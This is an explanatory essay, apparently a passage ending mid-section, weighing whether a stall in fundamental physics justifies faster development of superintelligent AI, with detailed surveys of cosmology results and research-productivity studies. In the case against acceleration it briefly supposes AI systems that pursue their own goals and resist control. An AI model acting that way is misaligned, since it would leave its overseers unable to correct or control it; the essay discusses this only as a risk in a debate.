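# Stalled Fundamental Physics and the Case For and Against Faster AI

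## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Fundamental physics is the search for the basic laws of matter, forces, space and time, including the parts of cosmology that bear on those laws. Some writers argue that this search has slowed since the 1970s, and that the slowdown is a reason to want artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, and soon. Others answer that speeding up science this way could endanger humanity.

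Dark matter is a good example of the problems they have in mind. Stars far from the centres of galaxies move so fast that the gravity of the visible matter could not keep them in orbit. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain a large amount of matter that neither gives off nor absorbs light. The universe contains about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Astronomers had good evidence for dark matter by the end of the 1970s. Experimenters have since looked for it with detectors deep underground and in particle collisions, but nobody yet knows what it is.

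Physicists describe the known world with two main theories. The Standard Model covers the known particles and every known force except gravity, and theorists had essentially completed it by the mid-1970s. None of its particles fits what astronomers know about dark matter. General relativity, which Albert Einstein presented in 1915, describes gravity as the bending of space and time by matter and energy.

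Cosmologists apply general relativity to the whole universe in the standard cosmological model. In that model, the universe is about 5 percent ordinary matter, about a quarter dark matter, and nearly all the rest dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion. The model fits many observations well, but it does not explain what dark matter and dark energy are. Physicists also have no agreed theory that joins general relativity to quantum theory, the basis of the Standard Model of particle physics.

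In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, asks what time and gravity are and how they fit with the quantum world. He finds it amazing that there has been so little progress on these questions in "fifty-plus years", and thinks AI could help answer them.

The AI in this debate is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, including research. Nobody has built such a system yet. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) called it an "ultraintelligent machine". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence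 explosion", a term that now means a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

Good thought that this would "unquestionably" happen. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a later paper on how fast such a process might run, notes that many people have since questioned it. One reason for doubt is that each round of improvement might be harder than the last, so the rise could be slow or level off. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky quotes the passage but stops just before that condition, which much of the later argument depends on.

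An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers use the term more loosely. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) uses it as shorthand that also includes catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The strict sense matters here because people could eventually recover from such a catastrophe.

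### The case for acceleration

Writers rarely set out every step of the case for acceleration. In order, the steps are these:

1. Fundamental physics has slowed. Since the 1970s physicists have found few new basic laws.
2. A shortage of intelligence is a large part of the cause. The remaining problems are too hard for the people working on them.
3. AI can supply what is missing.
4. Having the results sooner is worth a great deal.
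5. The added risk is smaller than that gain.

If all five hold, society should develop more capable AI faster than it otherwise would.

The claimed slowdown is in the discovery of new laws, so it is compatible with physicists continuing to confirm old predictions. In 2012, for example, they detected the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the Standard Model, almost fifty years after theorists proposed it. The investor Peter Thiel makes a broader complaint, that science and technology in general have stagnated since about 1970, which would need broader evidence.

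A problem in physics can stay unsolved because nobody has had the right idea, or because nobody has the measurements needed to distinguish a right idea from a wrong one. Theorists have proposed many particles that could be dark matter, but none has been detected. Joining gravity to quantum theory seems more to lack the right idea, though relevant experiments are scarce there too. Hassabis attributes the slow progress partly to the complexity of the questions. On that view, intelligence is the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step in research, which limits the gain from speeding up the others. If the bottleneck is instead building a bigger collider or a better telescope, even a brilliant theorist, human or artificial, may have to wait for it.

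Even if physics is stalled for lack of intelligence, AI would still have to supply the right kind. Hassabis looks for three things in a problem before his researchers apply current AI methods to it: a huge space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had about 150,000 known structures to learn from, but nobody has a comparable collection of correct fundamental theories.

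Hassabis also says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. To test whether AI can do it, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 he said that the systems of the day clearly could not. The premise is about later systems, so this does not refute it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more hopeful about those systems and imagines a world in 2035 that may have gone from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting on space colonization the next.

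The last two steps are about value. If AI reveals the nature of dark matter in 2040 and physicists would otherwise have found it in 2060, the benefit of AI is having the answer twenty years earlier. Likewise, only the extra risk that comes from speed counts against going faster, because people would run some of the risk of building AI on a slower path too.

A simple inequality puts the two together. Let T be the number of years by which acceleration brings the results forward, and V the value of having them one year earlier. Let Δp be the added probability of an existential catastrophe, and L the value of everything humanity would lose in one. Acceleration is then worthwhile if

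T × V > Δp × L.

Suppose that developing AI faster brings the answers forward by twenty years and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Going faster is then justified only if getting the answers twenty years earlier is worth more than a thousandth of everything extinction would destroy. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and some people reject it when human survival is at stake.

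Some of the five steps are less essential than others. AI might speed up physics even if physics had never slowed, so a general case for using AI in science does not need the stall. The stall adds a special reason for urgency, because without AI the answers may be very far off, which makes T large. Likewise, AI might help to design better detectors even if physics is held back by a lack of data. Someone who thinks so would give up the claim about a shortage of intelligence but could still keep a version of the argument.

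### The case against acceleration

The opposing argument also has five steps:

1. Greater intelligence brings dangerous knowledge sooner. People who learn how nature works also learn new ways to do harm with it.
2. Greater intelligence brings dangerous agents sooner. AI systems able to do original physics might pursue goals of their own and resist control.
3. Going faster leaves less time to prepare. Both dangers may arrive before people have the defences, the laws and the methods of control to deal with them.
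4. Some of the harm could be permanent, as extinction would be.
5. Earlier discoveries cannot make good a permanent loss, whereas a late discovery still does most of the good that an early one would have done.

If these hold, a stall in physics is a poor reason to hurry.

Nielsen relies mainly on the point about knowledge, because he thinks any deep understanding of reality can be used to help or to harm. Good's condition that the machine be docile belongs with the point about agents. The step about preparation makes this an argument about speed. If extra time did not make AI safer, the dangers would be just as great whenever people built it, and would count against building it at all.

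Both arguments assume that AI will be very good at science. Someone who expects AI to contribute little to physics has no strong reason to accept the case for acceleration, and less reason to fear what AI might discover. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI "will help us understand the universe" but brings "immense and grave risks".

### Building AI and building it faster

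People in this debate often conflate three claims: that humanity should build superintelligence at some point, that it should do so soon, and that it should do so as fast as possible. Only the last two are about speed. By itself, the value of knowing what dark matter is supports only the first. An argument for speed must also show that humanity would lose something significant by waiting.

People who want to stop AI development now may still accept that humanity should build superintelligence one day. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay, and with genetically engineered people of exceptional ability guiding the transition.

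The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for developing very capable AI soon. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may turn up if the patient waits, but the disease may kill the patient first. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

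His case also has little to do with physics. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and most of the gain comes from medicine that would let them live much longer. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He also cites his 2003 work, which considered future generations and found that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

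Good also took a position on timing, stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The word "early" makes this a stronger claim about speed than anything in his argument for the intelligence explosion, which concerns what such a machine could do whenever it arrives.

The clearest supporters of "as fast as possible" are the effective accelerationists. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, founded the movement, and a segment of his interview on the podcast Manifold is titled "Accelerate or Die". Hassabis also has great hopes for AI, but he does not go so far. McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that his plan for DeepMind in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". But Hassabis also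 fears a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and wants regulation that can keep pace with them.

### Which premise each opponent rejects

Critics of acceleration disagree with different parts of the argument, and an answer to one of them may be no answer to the next.

A physicist may deny that there is a stall, counting as fundamental the discoveries since the 1970s that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Another may agree that there is a stall but blame it on a lack of data, or on the way universities and funders choose projects, rather than on a shortage of intelligence. A third may doubt that AI can form the new concepts that physics needs, however well it does on problems with a clear measure of success.

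A person could also accept all of that and see no hurry. The laws of physics will stay the same, and someone may care a great deal about learning them without caring much whether it happens in this decade or fifty years later. They can reject the high value placed on having the results sooner without holding any view about whether AI is dangerous.

Most critics who write about AI risk dispute the final comparison between the gain and the added risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing. Bostrom does recommend a pause, so he and Häggström disagree partly about whether "soon, with a pause" counts as acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects to Altman's essay because he thinks things will not turn out fine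 by default, an objection that would stand even if Altman were right about high-energy physics.

In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that superintelligence might treat humans as humans treated the dodo, but that it might also bring about an extremely good world. He would gladly accept a good outcome in which AI had taken over scientific discovery from him and his colleagues. His talk leaves open how fast humanity should move toward that outcome, which makes his position on faster AI harder to classify.

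Supporters of acceleration reject different steps of the case against it. Some deny that going faster raises the total danger. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with good aims could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, so waiting for it is dangerous too. He also rejects the idea that delay does little harm. A discovery in physics may be able to wait fifty years, but most people now alive will die before then, and a cure that comes too late is a permanent loss for them.

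## Has progress in fundamental physics and cosmology slowed?

Whether progress has slowed depends on what counts as progress. Physicists can discover a new law, confirm one proposed earlier, or observe something that no accepted law explains. They can also search for something and fail to find it, which rules out ideas without replacing them. Since the mid-1970s they have confirmed and ruled out a great deal and made a few very surprising observations, but they appear to have discovered very few new laws.

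### New laws up to the 1970s

Between 1900 and the mid-1970s, physicists replaced most of what they had believed about matter, space and time. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity ten years later. Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s. By about 1950 theorists had a quantum theory of electricity, magnetism and light that agreed with experiment to many decimal places.

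Physicists developed most of the Standard Model in about a decade. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. The same year Peter Higgs and several other theorists showed how a field filling all of space could give particles mass. Steven Weinberg used that idea in 1967 to join electromagnetism to the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In 1973 theorists found the right equations for the strong force, which holds quarks together.

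Experimenters kept pace with theorists. In 1973 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw a new kind of weak interaction that Weinberg's theory required. A year later two American teams found a fourth kind of quark, which theorists had also predicted. A theorist at the time could expect to learn within a few years whether an idea was right.

### Confirmations since then

Many of the famous discoveries since the 1970s confirmed theories that physicists already had. CERN found the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak force, in 1983. Fermilab found the sixth and heaviest quark, the top quark, in 1995. The Higgs boson followed in 2012 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Einstein had predicted these ripples in space and time about a century earlier.

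Finding the Higgs boson was important because without it, or something else playing the same role, the Standard Model would have given nonsensical probabilities at energies the LHC can reach. The theory also did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, so physicists had to measure it. Gravitational waves gave astronomers a new way to observe the universe. But none of these discoveries changed the basic equations.

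### The surprises of 1998

Two discoveries announced in 1998 were different, because they did not fit the theories of the day.

One discovery concerned neutrinos, very light particles that pass through almost anything. Cosmic rays produce them all over the Earth's atmosphere, so a detector should receive about as many from below, through the Earth, as from above. Super-Kamiokande, a tank holding 50,000 tonnes of water in a Japanese mine, recorded only about half as many of one type from below. The missing neutrinos had changed into another type on their longer journey, which they can do only if they have mass. In the Standard Model of the 1970s, neutrinos had no mass. Physicists know several ways to add mass to the model, but experiments have not yet shown which is right.

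The other was the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Two teams measured the brightness of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that reach roughly the same peak brightness, so the ones that look dimmer are farther away. According to *Cosmology since the first Astro/Cosmo Moriond meeting* (2026), each team had about fifty by 1998, and the distant ones were fainter than they would be in any universe whose expansion was slowing.

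A few cosmologists had half expected this. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that Joshua Frieman and a colleague planned a workshop in 1997 on a possible "missing energy" in the universe, and only a few dozen people signed up. After the supernova results came out, many more people wanted to come.

The simplest explanation of the acceleration, however, is the cosmological constant, a term Einstein added to general relativity in 1917 that gives empty space an energy that never changes. Cosmologists can fit the acceleration by giving the constant the right value, but they cannot explain why it has that value. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) note in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* that it is many orders of magnitude smaller than a naive calculation from quantum theory suggests.

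Physicists have made fundamental discoveries since the 1970s. In 1998 they learned that the Standard Model was incomplete and that most of the energy in the universe was of an unknown kind. Nearly thirty years later, neither discovery has led to a new law that physicists agree on.

### Searches that have found nothing

Theorists have proposed many extensions of the Standard Model, and experimenters have spent decades looking for the particles and processes these would imply.

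The most popular extension of the Standard Model is supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner that is usually much heavier. It could explain why the Higgs boson is so light, and the lightest partner could be dark matter. The LHC has found no partners. In its research teams' benchmark scenarios, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force must weigh more than about 2 trillion electronvolts, over 2,000 times as much as a proton. The limits are weaker if the partners decay in ways that are hard to detect, and heavier partners could still exist. But the heavier they are, the less well they explain why the Higgs boson is so light, which was a main reason for expecting them.

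Direct searches for dark matter have become far more sensitive but have not made a discovery. Most have looked for weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, which would occasionally bump into an atomic nucleus. LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector in a former gold mine in South Dakota, uses several tonnes of liquid xenon to look for these collisions. In 2024 its team reported none above the expected background. The result implies that a proton or neutron presents a target area of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres to a WIMP about forty times as heavy as a proton. That limit is roughly 20,000 times tighter than the one from XENON10, a smaller xenon detector, in the late 2000s.

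In September 2026, American researchers said that LUX-ZEPLIN might have detected a dark matter particle, according to Qubit's *Egymilliárd galaxis megfigyelésével indított az európai űrtávcső* (2026). The signal could come from a WIMP, but Qubit adds that it does not yet count as a discovery. Similar xenon detectors in Italy and China can look for the same signal, and dark matter remains an unsolved problem until one of them detects it. If the signal is real, it would be the most important result in particle physics since at least the Higgs boson, and much more surprising than the Higgs was.

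The search for proton decay is older. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that joined the strong force to the electromagnetic and weak forces. It implied that protons decay after roughly 10³⁰ years on average. Even at that rate, a large enough tank of water holds so many protons that a few should decay every year. Experiments ruled out the simplest version of the theory in the 1980s. Super-Kamiokande has since shown that, for the decay this theory favours, the average lifetime is more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. More complicated versions allow longer lifetimes and have not been ruled out.

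### The muon's magnetic moment

Physicists measure the strength of a hint in sigma (σ), which is roughly the gap between a result and its expected value divided by the uncertainty. If the accepted theory is right, chance alone produces a discrepancy of 3σ or more about once in 370 tries, and one of 5σ or more about once in 1.7 million. Particle physicists usually ask for 5σ before they claim a discovery. These odds don't account for mistakes in the instrument or in the theoretical prediction.

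The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends slightly on every kind of particle that exists, including undiscovered ones. A precise measurement that disagreed with the Standard Model would therefore be evidence of new particles.

For several years, measurements of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment seemed to disagree with the Standard Model's prediction. In 2021 a team at Fermilab reported a measurement that, combined with an older one from Brookhaven National Laboratory, differed from the prediction by 4.2σ. New data in 2023 raised the difference to about 5σ. Fermilab's final result, in June 2025, agreed with its earlier ones and was accurate to 127 parts per billion.

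By then the prediction had changed. The hardest part of the calculation is the effect of quarks and the strong force. The 2020 prediction based that part on measurements of colliding electrons and positrons, while the version an international group of theorists published in 2025 used large computer simulations of the strong force. The new prediction is only about 0.6σ from the measurement.

The muon's magnetic moment no longer provides evidence of new physics, but the question is not quite settled. Measurements of electron-positron collisions disagree with one another, and nobody has fully explained why. The theoretical prediction is also about four times less precise than the experiment, so new particles could still have a small effect.

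### Dark energy that may be changing

The hint that cosmologists now discuss most comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Its results suggest that the density of dark energy might change over time, which would not happen if dark energy were a cosmological constant.

DESI uses a natural ruler. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, about 500 million light years today. By measuring how large that distance looks at different times in the past, cosmologists can work out how fast the universe was expanding. They usually describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and let it vary in a simple way:

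w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its size today, so a = 1 now. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar et al., March 2025) reported on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies). Taken alone, the data fit well with a cosmological constant, meaning dark energy that does not change. But the values they imply for the universe's other properties differ by 2.3σ from those implied by the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Allowing dark energy to change over time removes most of this disagreement. Together, the two datasets favour changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding supernovae gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which supernova collection is used.

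Later work has narrowed that range. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, trace how the numbers moved and add a result of their own, from a merged collection of 2,884 likely supernovae:

| Supernovae combined with DESI and the microwave background | DESI's first data release | DESI's second data release | After corrections to the supernova data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
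| Union3 | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |
| Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey merged | | | 3.3σ |

The last column mixes slightly different statistical methods, but the pattern is clear enough. The highest figures have fallen, the lowest has risen, and all now lie a little above 3σ. The four results share the DESI and microwave background data and many of the same supernovae, so they are not independent confirmations.

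The largest fall in significance came from a recalibration of the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) reports odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, which it describes as only a weak preference. For someone who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand, those odds leave about a one in six chance that dark energy is constant. Camilleri and colleagues point out that the correction barely changed the result from supernovae alone. It lowered the significance of the combined result by a full sigma because that result depends on small mismatches between different kinds of data.

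Abbott and colleagues tested how much the hint of a departure from a cosmological constant depends on any one kind of data. Using only the Dark Energy Survey, which measures supernovae, how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends their light, they found a 2.2σ departure. Adding data from DESI and the microwave background raised it to 3.0σ. When they left out each kind of data in turn, the figure ranged from 2.3σ to 3.2σ. It was 2.6σ without supernovae, so the hint does not come from supernova calibration alone.

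*Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026), a more sceptical analysis of the DESI data, tests how well each model predicts data withheld from it. Supernovae give very little support to changing dark energy in this test, and all the support from the galaxy measurements comes from one sample of bright red galaxies, whose light left roughly six to seven billion years ago. In *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations*, Sanders, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared different types of galaxy in the same regions of space and found no sign of error, and their reanalysis still favours changing dark energy. But they could make this comparison only for more distant galaxies. No other type in their analysis overlaps with the disputed sample, so they included that sample unchanged.

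Experts remain divided. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe's expansion may differ from what cosmologists expected. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. Those odds are close to the 4.2σ of March 2025. The present figure is 3.2σ, or about 1 in 700, so the evidence is weaker now than when Efstathiou rejected their interpretation.

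DESI's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, should appear in 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. The first large data set from the European space telescope Euclid, covering over 900 million galaxies, came out on 12 November 2026, and the first complete release is expected in mid-2027, according to *Daten zu über 900 Millionen Galaxien und mehr* (2026).

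Even a 5σ result would not give physicists a new law, because the formula for w is a straight line chosen for convenience and doesn't explain what dark energy is. Camilleri and colleagues find best-fit values of about −0.86 for w₀ and about −0.60 for wₐ, which mean that the density of dark energy rose until the universe was about three-quarters of its present size and has fallen since. Abbott and colleagues note that the simplest theories of changing dark energy, which add a single new field, cannot produce this rise and fall.

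### The case that physics has stalled

People were arguing that fundamental physics was in trouble well before these results. In *The End of Science* (1996), the science writer John Horgan predicted that physicists would stop finding new fundamental laws. He thought a few diehards would "practice physics in a nonempirical, ironic mode", arguing about theories that no experiment could test. His main example was string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with quantum theory.

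The physicists David Gross and Edward Witten replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that year. According to the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, they argued that new revolutions were on the way and that two colliders, the Tevatron at Fermilab and LEP at CERN, were about to test promising ideas such as supersymmetry. Both colliders have since closed without finding it. This supports Horgan's case, but a failed forecast of a revolution is not enough to show that revolutions have ended permanently.

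The theoretical physicist Lee Smolin made a more limited complaint in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006). He argued that physicists knew no more for certain about the basic laws than they had in the 1970s, whereas each generation in the previous two centuries had learned a great deal. In a 2018 blog post titled *The present phase of stagnation in the foundations of physics is not normal*, Sabine Hossenfelder, also a theoretical physicist, pointed to one null result after another. She and Smolin both blame the way theorists work and want them to change it, so unlike Horgan, they think progress could resume.

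Woit thinks Horgan's case was good in 1996 and has grown stronger, though in *The End of (one type of) Physics* (2018) he defends it only for theoretical high-energy physics, the study of particles and forces. The mathematical physicist John Baez similarly writes in *The Future of Physics* that progress on the basic laws of matter, space and time "has slowed to a crawl since 1980", despite an immense amount of work.

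In 2020 Robbert Dijkgraaf, a string theorist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in Quanta that physics is not finished. He wrote that science was shifting "from studying what is to what could be", with physicists designing new materials and other systems from building blocks they already understand. In *Contemplating the End of Physics*, Woit (2020) reads this as a quiet admission that Horgan was right, since Dijkgraaf seemed to be offering new uses for known laws rather than the new laws Gross and Witten had promised.

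Baez shares Woit's view of the slowdown but disagreed with that reading in the comments, quoting Dijkgraaf's remark that physics will not be complete while dark matter and dark energy remain mysterious. Woit answered that Horgan had never said the open problems would run out, only that physicists would stop making progress on them. Woit's account of Dijkgraaf therefore seems fair about the essay's emphasis, but it goes too far if it means that Dijkgraaf thinks the search for laws is over.

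In the same exchange, Woit said that dark energy appeared to be a single unexplained number that nobody had a workable idea for calculating. That was a reasonable summary in 2020. If DESI's hint holds up, that summary will be wrong, and theorists will have to explain how dark energy has changed over time.

### The case that it has not

Physicists who deny that progress has stalled can point to theory. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory of gravity in a certain kind of universe is exactly equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on that universe's boundary. Theorists have since used this and related ideas to study how black holes store information. Many believe they are close to solving a problem Stephen Hawking raised in the 1970s, by showing that black holes do not destroy the information that falls into them. This is progress in understanding what a theory of quantum gravity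 could be like. But Maldacena's universe curves in a way that ours does not, and nobody has tested these results by experiment, so they do not show that theorists have found a law of nature.

Cosmology provides stronger evidence against a slowdown. As late as the early 1990s, astronomers disagreed by almost a factor of two about how fast the universe is expanding. Now the main methods differ by less than a tenth, and cosmologists take even that gap seriously as a possible sign of new physics. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports how strongly matter clusters, to a precision of about 1.5 percent, using the shapes of 140 million galaxies. Most such work refines numbers within an existing model. But better measurements also revealed in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating, and later produced the DESI hint, so it is hard to say that observational cosmology has slowed at all.

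Other branches of physics are thriving too. Baez himself praises the design of surprising new forms of matter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Woit's post, called this kind of research engineering because it explores what people can build with known laws. The mathematician Peter Shor objected to a similar remark by another commenter, arguing that physicists also build new materials to understand things they cannot yet explain. Shor is right that this is basic science, but it is not usually a search for the fundamental laws, so its success does not affect the narrower claim about fundamental physics.

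The last reply is that the period from 1900 to 1975 was exceptional, and that fifty years without a new law is unremarkable over a longer history. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and physicists waited 228 years for Einstein to replace it. Confirmation can also take a long time, as it did for the Higgs boson, so someone may already have published the right theory of dark matter without anyone knowing it is right. Critics can answer that Newton had very few successors, while many thousands of physicists work today. This objection is about research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the effort spent, and it may well be correct. But anyone who calls the earlier period exceptional already accepts that discovery is slower now than it was then.

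### The narrow claim

Most of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "stall". Both sides can accept that since the mid-1970s physicists have not established a new, experimentally confirmed fundamental law that explains what the Standard Model and general relativity leave out, while they established several fundamental laws in the previous seventy-five years.

Neutrino mass comes closest to being an exception because it requires an addition to the Standard Model, but physicists do not know which one. The accelerating expansion of the universe is a weaker exception because the cosmological constant, which Einstein introduced in 1917, can still describe it, at least until DESI's hint that dark energy changes over time is settled.

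The claim that progress has slowed is consistent with a golden age of observation in cosmology and rapid progress in the rest of physics. Any slowdown is also relative to an exceptionally fast period, and fifty years is too short to tell whether it is permanent.

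## Is discovery getting harder across the sciences?

Far more physicists work today than in 1925, but they have found fewer new laws. If other sciences show the same pattern, the cause is probably not specific to physics. Researchers have looked for the pattern in scientists' opinions of past discoveries, in economic statistics and in how papers cite one another.

### How physicists rate past discoveries

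In 2018 Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, who later wrote *ASI existential risk*, published a survey in The Atlantic that asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and say which was more important. *Science is getting harder*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gives the example of physicists comparing giant magnetoresistance, an effect that engineers used in hard disks, with the Compton effect, which showed that light bounces off electrons as if it were made of particles. The survey had 93 physicists at leading universities judge 1,370 pairs.

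Collison and Nielsen then worked out how likely physicists were to prefer a discovery from one decade to one from another. If all decades were equally good, each would score about 50 percent. They dated a discovery by when someone made it, not when it won the prize.

Physics prizes from the 1900s scored poorly, perhaps because the Nobel committee was still deciding what the prize was for. One early prize, for example, went to a better way of lighting lighthouses. Scores were highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists worked out quantum mechanics and found the neutron. They then dropped, and despite a partial recovery in the 1960s, thanks to the Standard Model and the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s scored lower than the worst of those three. Chemists and life scientists rated the later decades only slightly higher than the earlier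 ones.

Over the same period the number of physicists rose enormously. With more people competing for one prize a year, the winning discoveries should have become more impressive, unless great discoveries were getting harder to make.

The survey has several weaknesses. Physicists have had a century to see the importance of a discovery from 1925, and they all learned about it as students. The physicists surveyed could also compare only discoveries that had won a Nobel Prize, so some of the best physics of the century is missing. The Nobel committee honoured Einstein for explaining the photoelectric effect, for example, but never gave a prize for relativity.

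The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. That count seems too low for physics. By 2018 the committee had honoured the creation of a new state of matter called a Bose-Einstein condensate (1995), the discoveries that the universe's expansion is accelerating and that neutrinos change type (both 1998), and work on graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015).

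Still, Nobel Prizes come later than they used to. Clancy reports that before the 1970s about 90 percent went to work less than twenty years old. By 2015 the share was close to half. UnHerd suggests that committees may have become more cautious or that progress may have slowed. Horgan favours the second explanation. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, he writes that recent physics prizes have all gone to new technologies or to work within long-established theories, except the one for the accelerating universe.

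### More researchers for the same progress

Economists can compare progress with effort more directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple formula:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen.

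Computer chips are their best-known case. Since the early 1970s engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so a workforce the size of the one back then would now produce growth of about 2 percent a year. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at 6.8 percent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

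For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. The country therefore has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Nintil notes that a later study applied their method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

The economy-wide figure could be misleading if the extra researchers are as productive as ever but work on new kinds of products. Bloom and his co-authors also looked at individual products, including chips and crops, and found that research productivity had fallen there too.

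A more basic objection is about what counts as steady progress. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times denser than they were in the early 1970s. The latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, so it may not be surprising that it took more people. Productivity has risen enormously when measured in transistors added per researcher.

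That objection is stronger for chips than for living standards. A rise in income from $1,000 to $2,000 probably matters more than one from $50,000 to $51,000, so economists have a good reason to measure growth in percentages. But the objection shows that the claim that ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one measures an idea.

The figures also don't show why productivity has fallen. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) contrasts two explanations. The White House science office appears to blame badly run universities and funding agencies, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make as knowledge has accumulated. If the White House is right, institutional reform could restore much of the lost productivity without AI.

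### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk claimed that scientific papers and patents break with the past less often than they once did. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive* covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Politicians soon cited its conclusion in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

Park, Leahey and Funk used a measure called the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption. The idea is that if a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it drew on. To score a paper, one counts three groups of later papers, usually over the following five years:

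- F, the papers that cite it but none of its references
- B, the papers that cite both it and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The score is 1 if every later paper cites only the new paper, and −1 if every later paper cites both it and its references.

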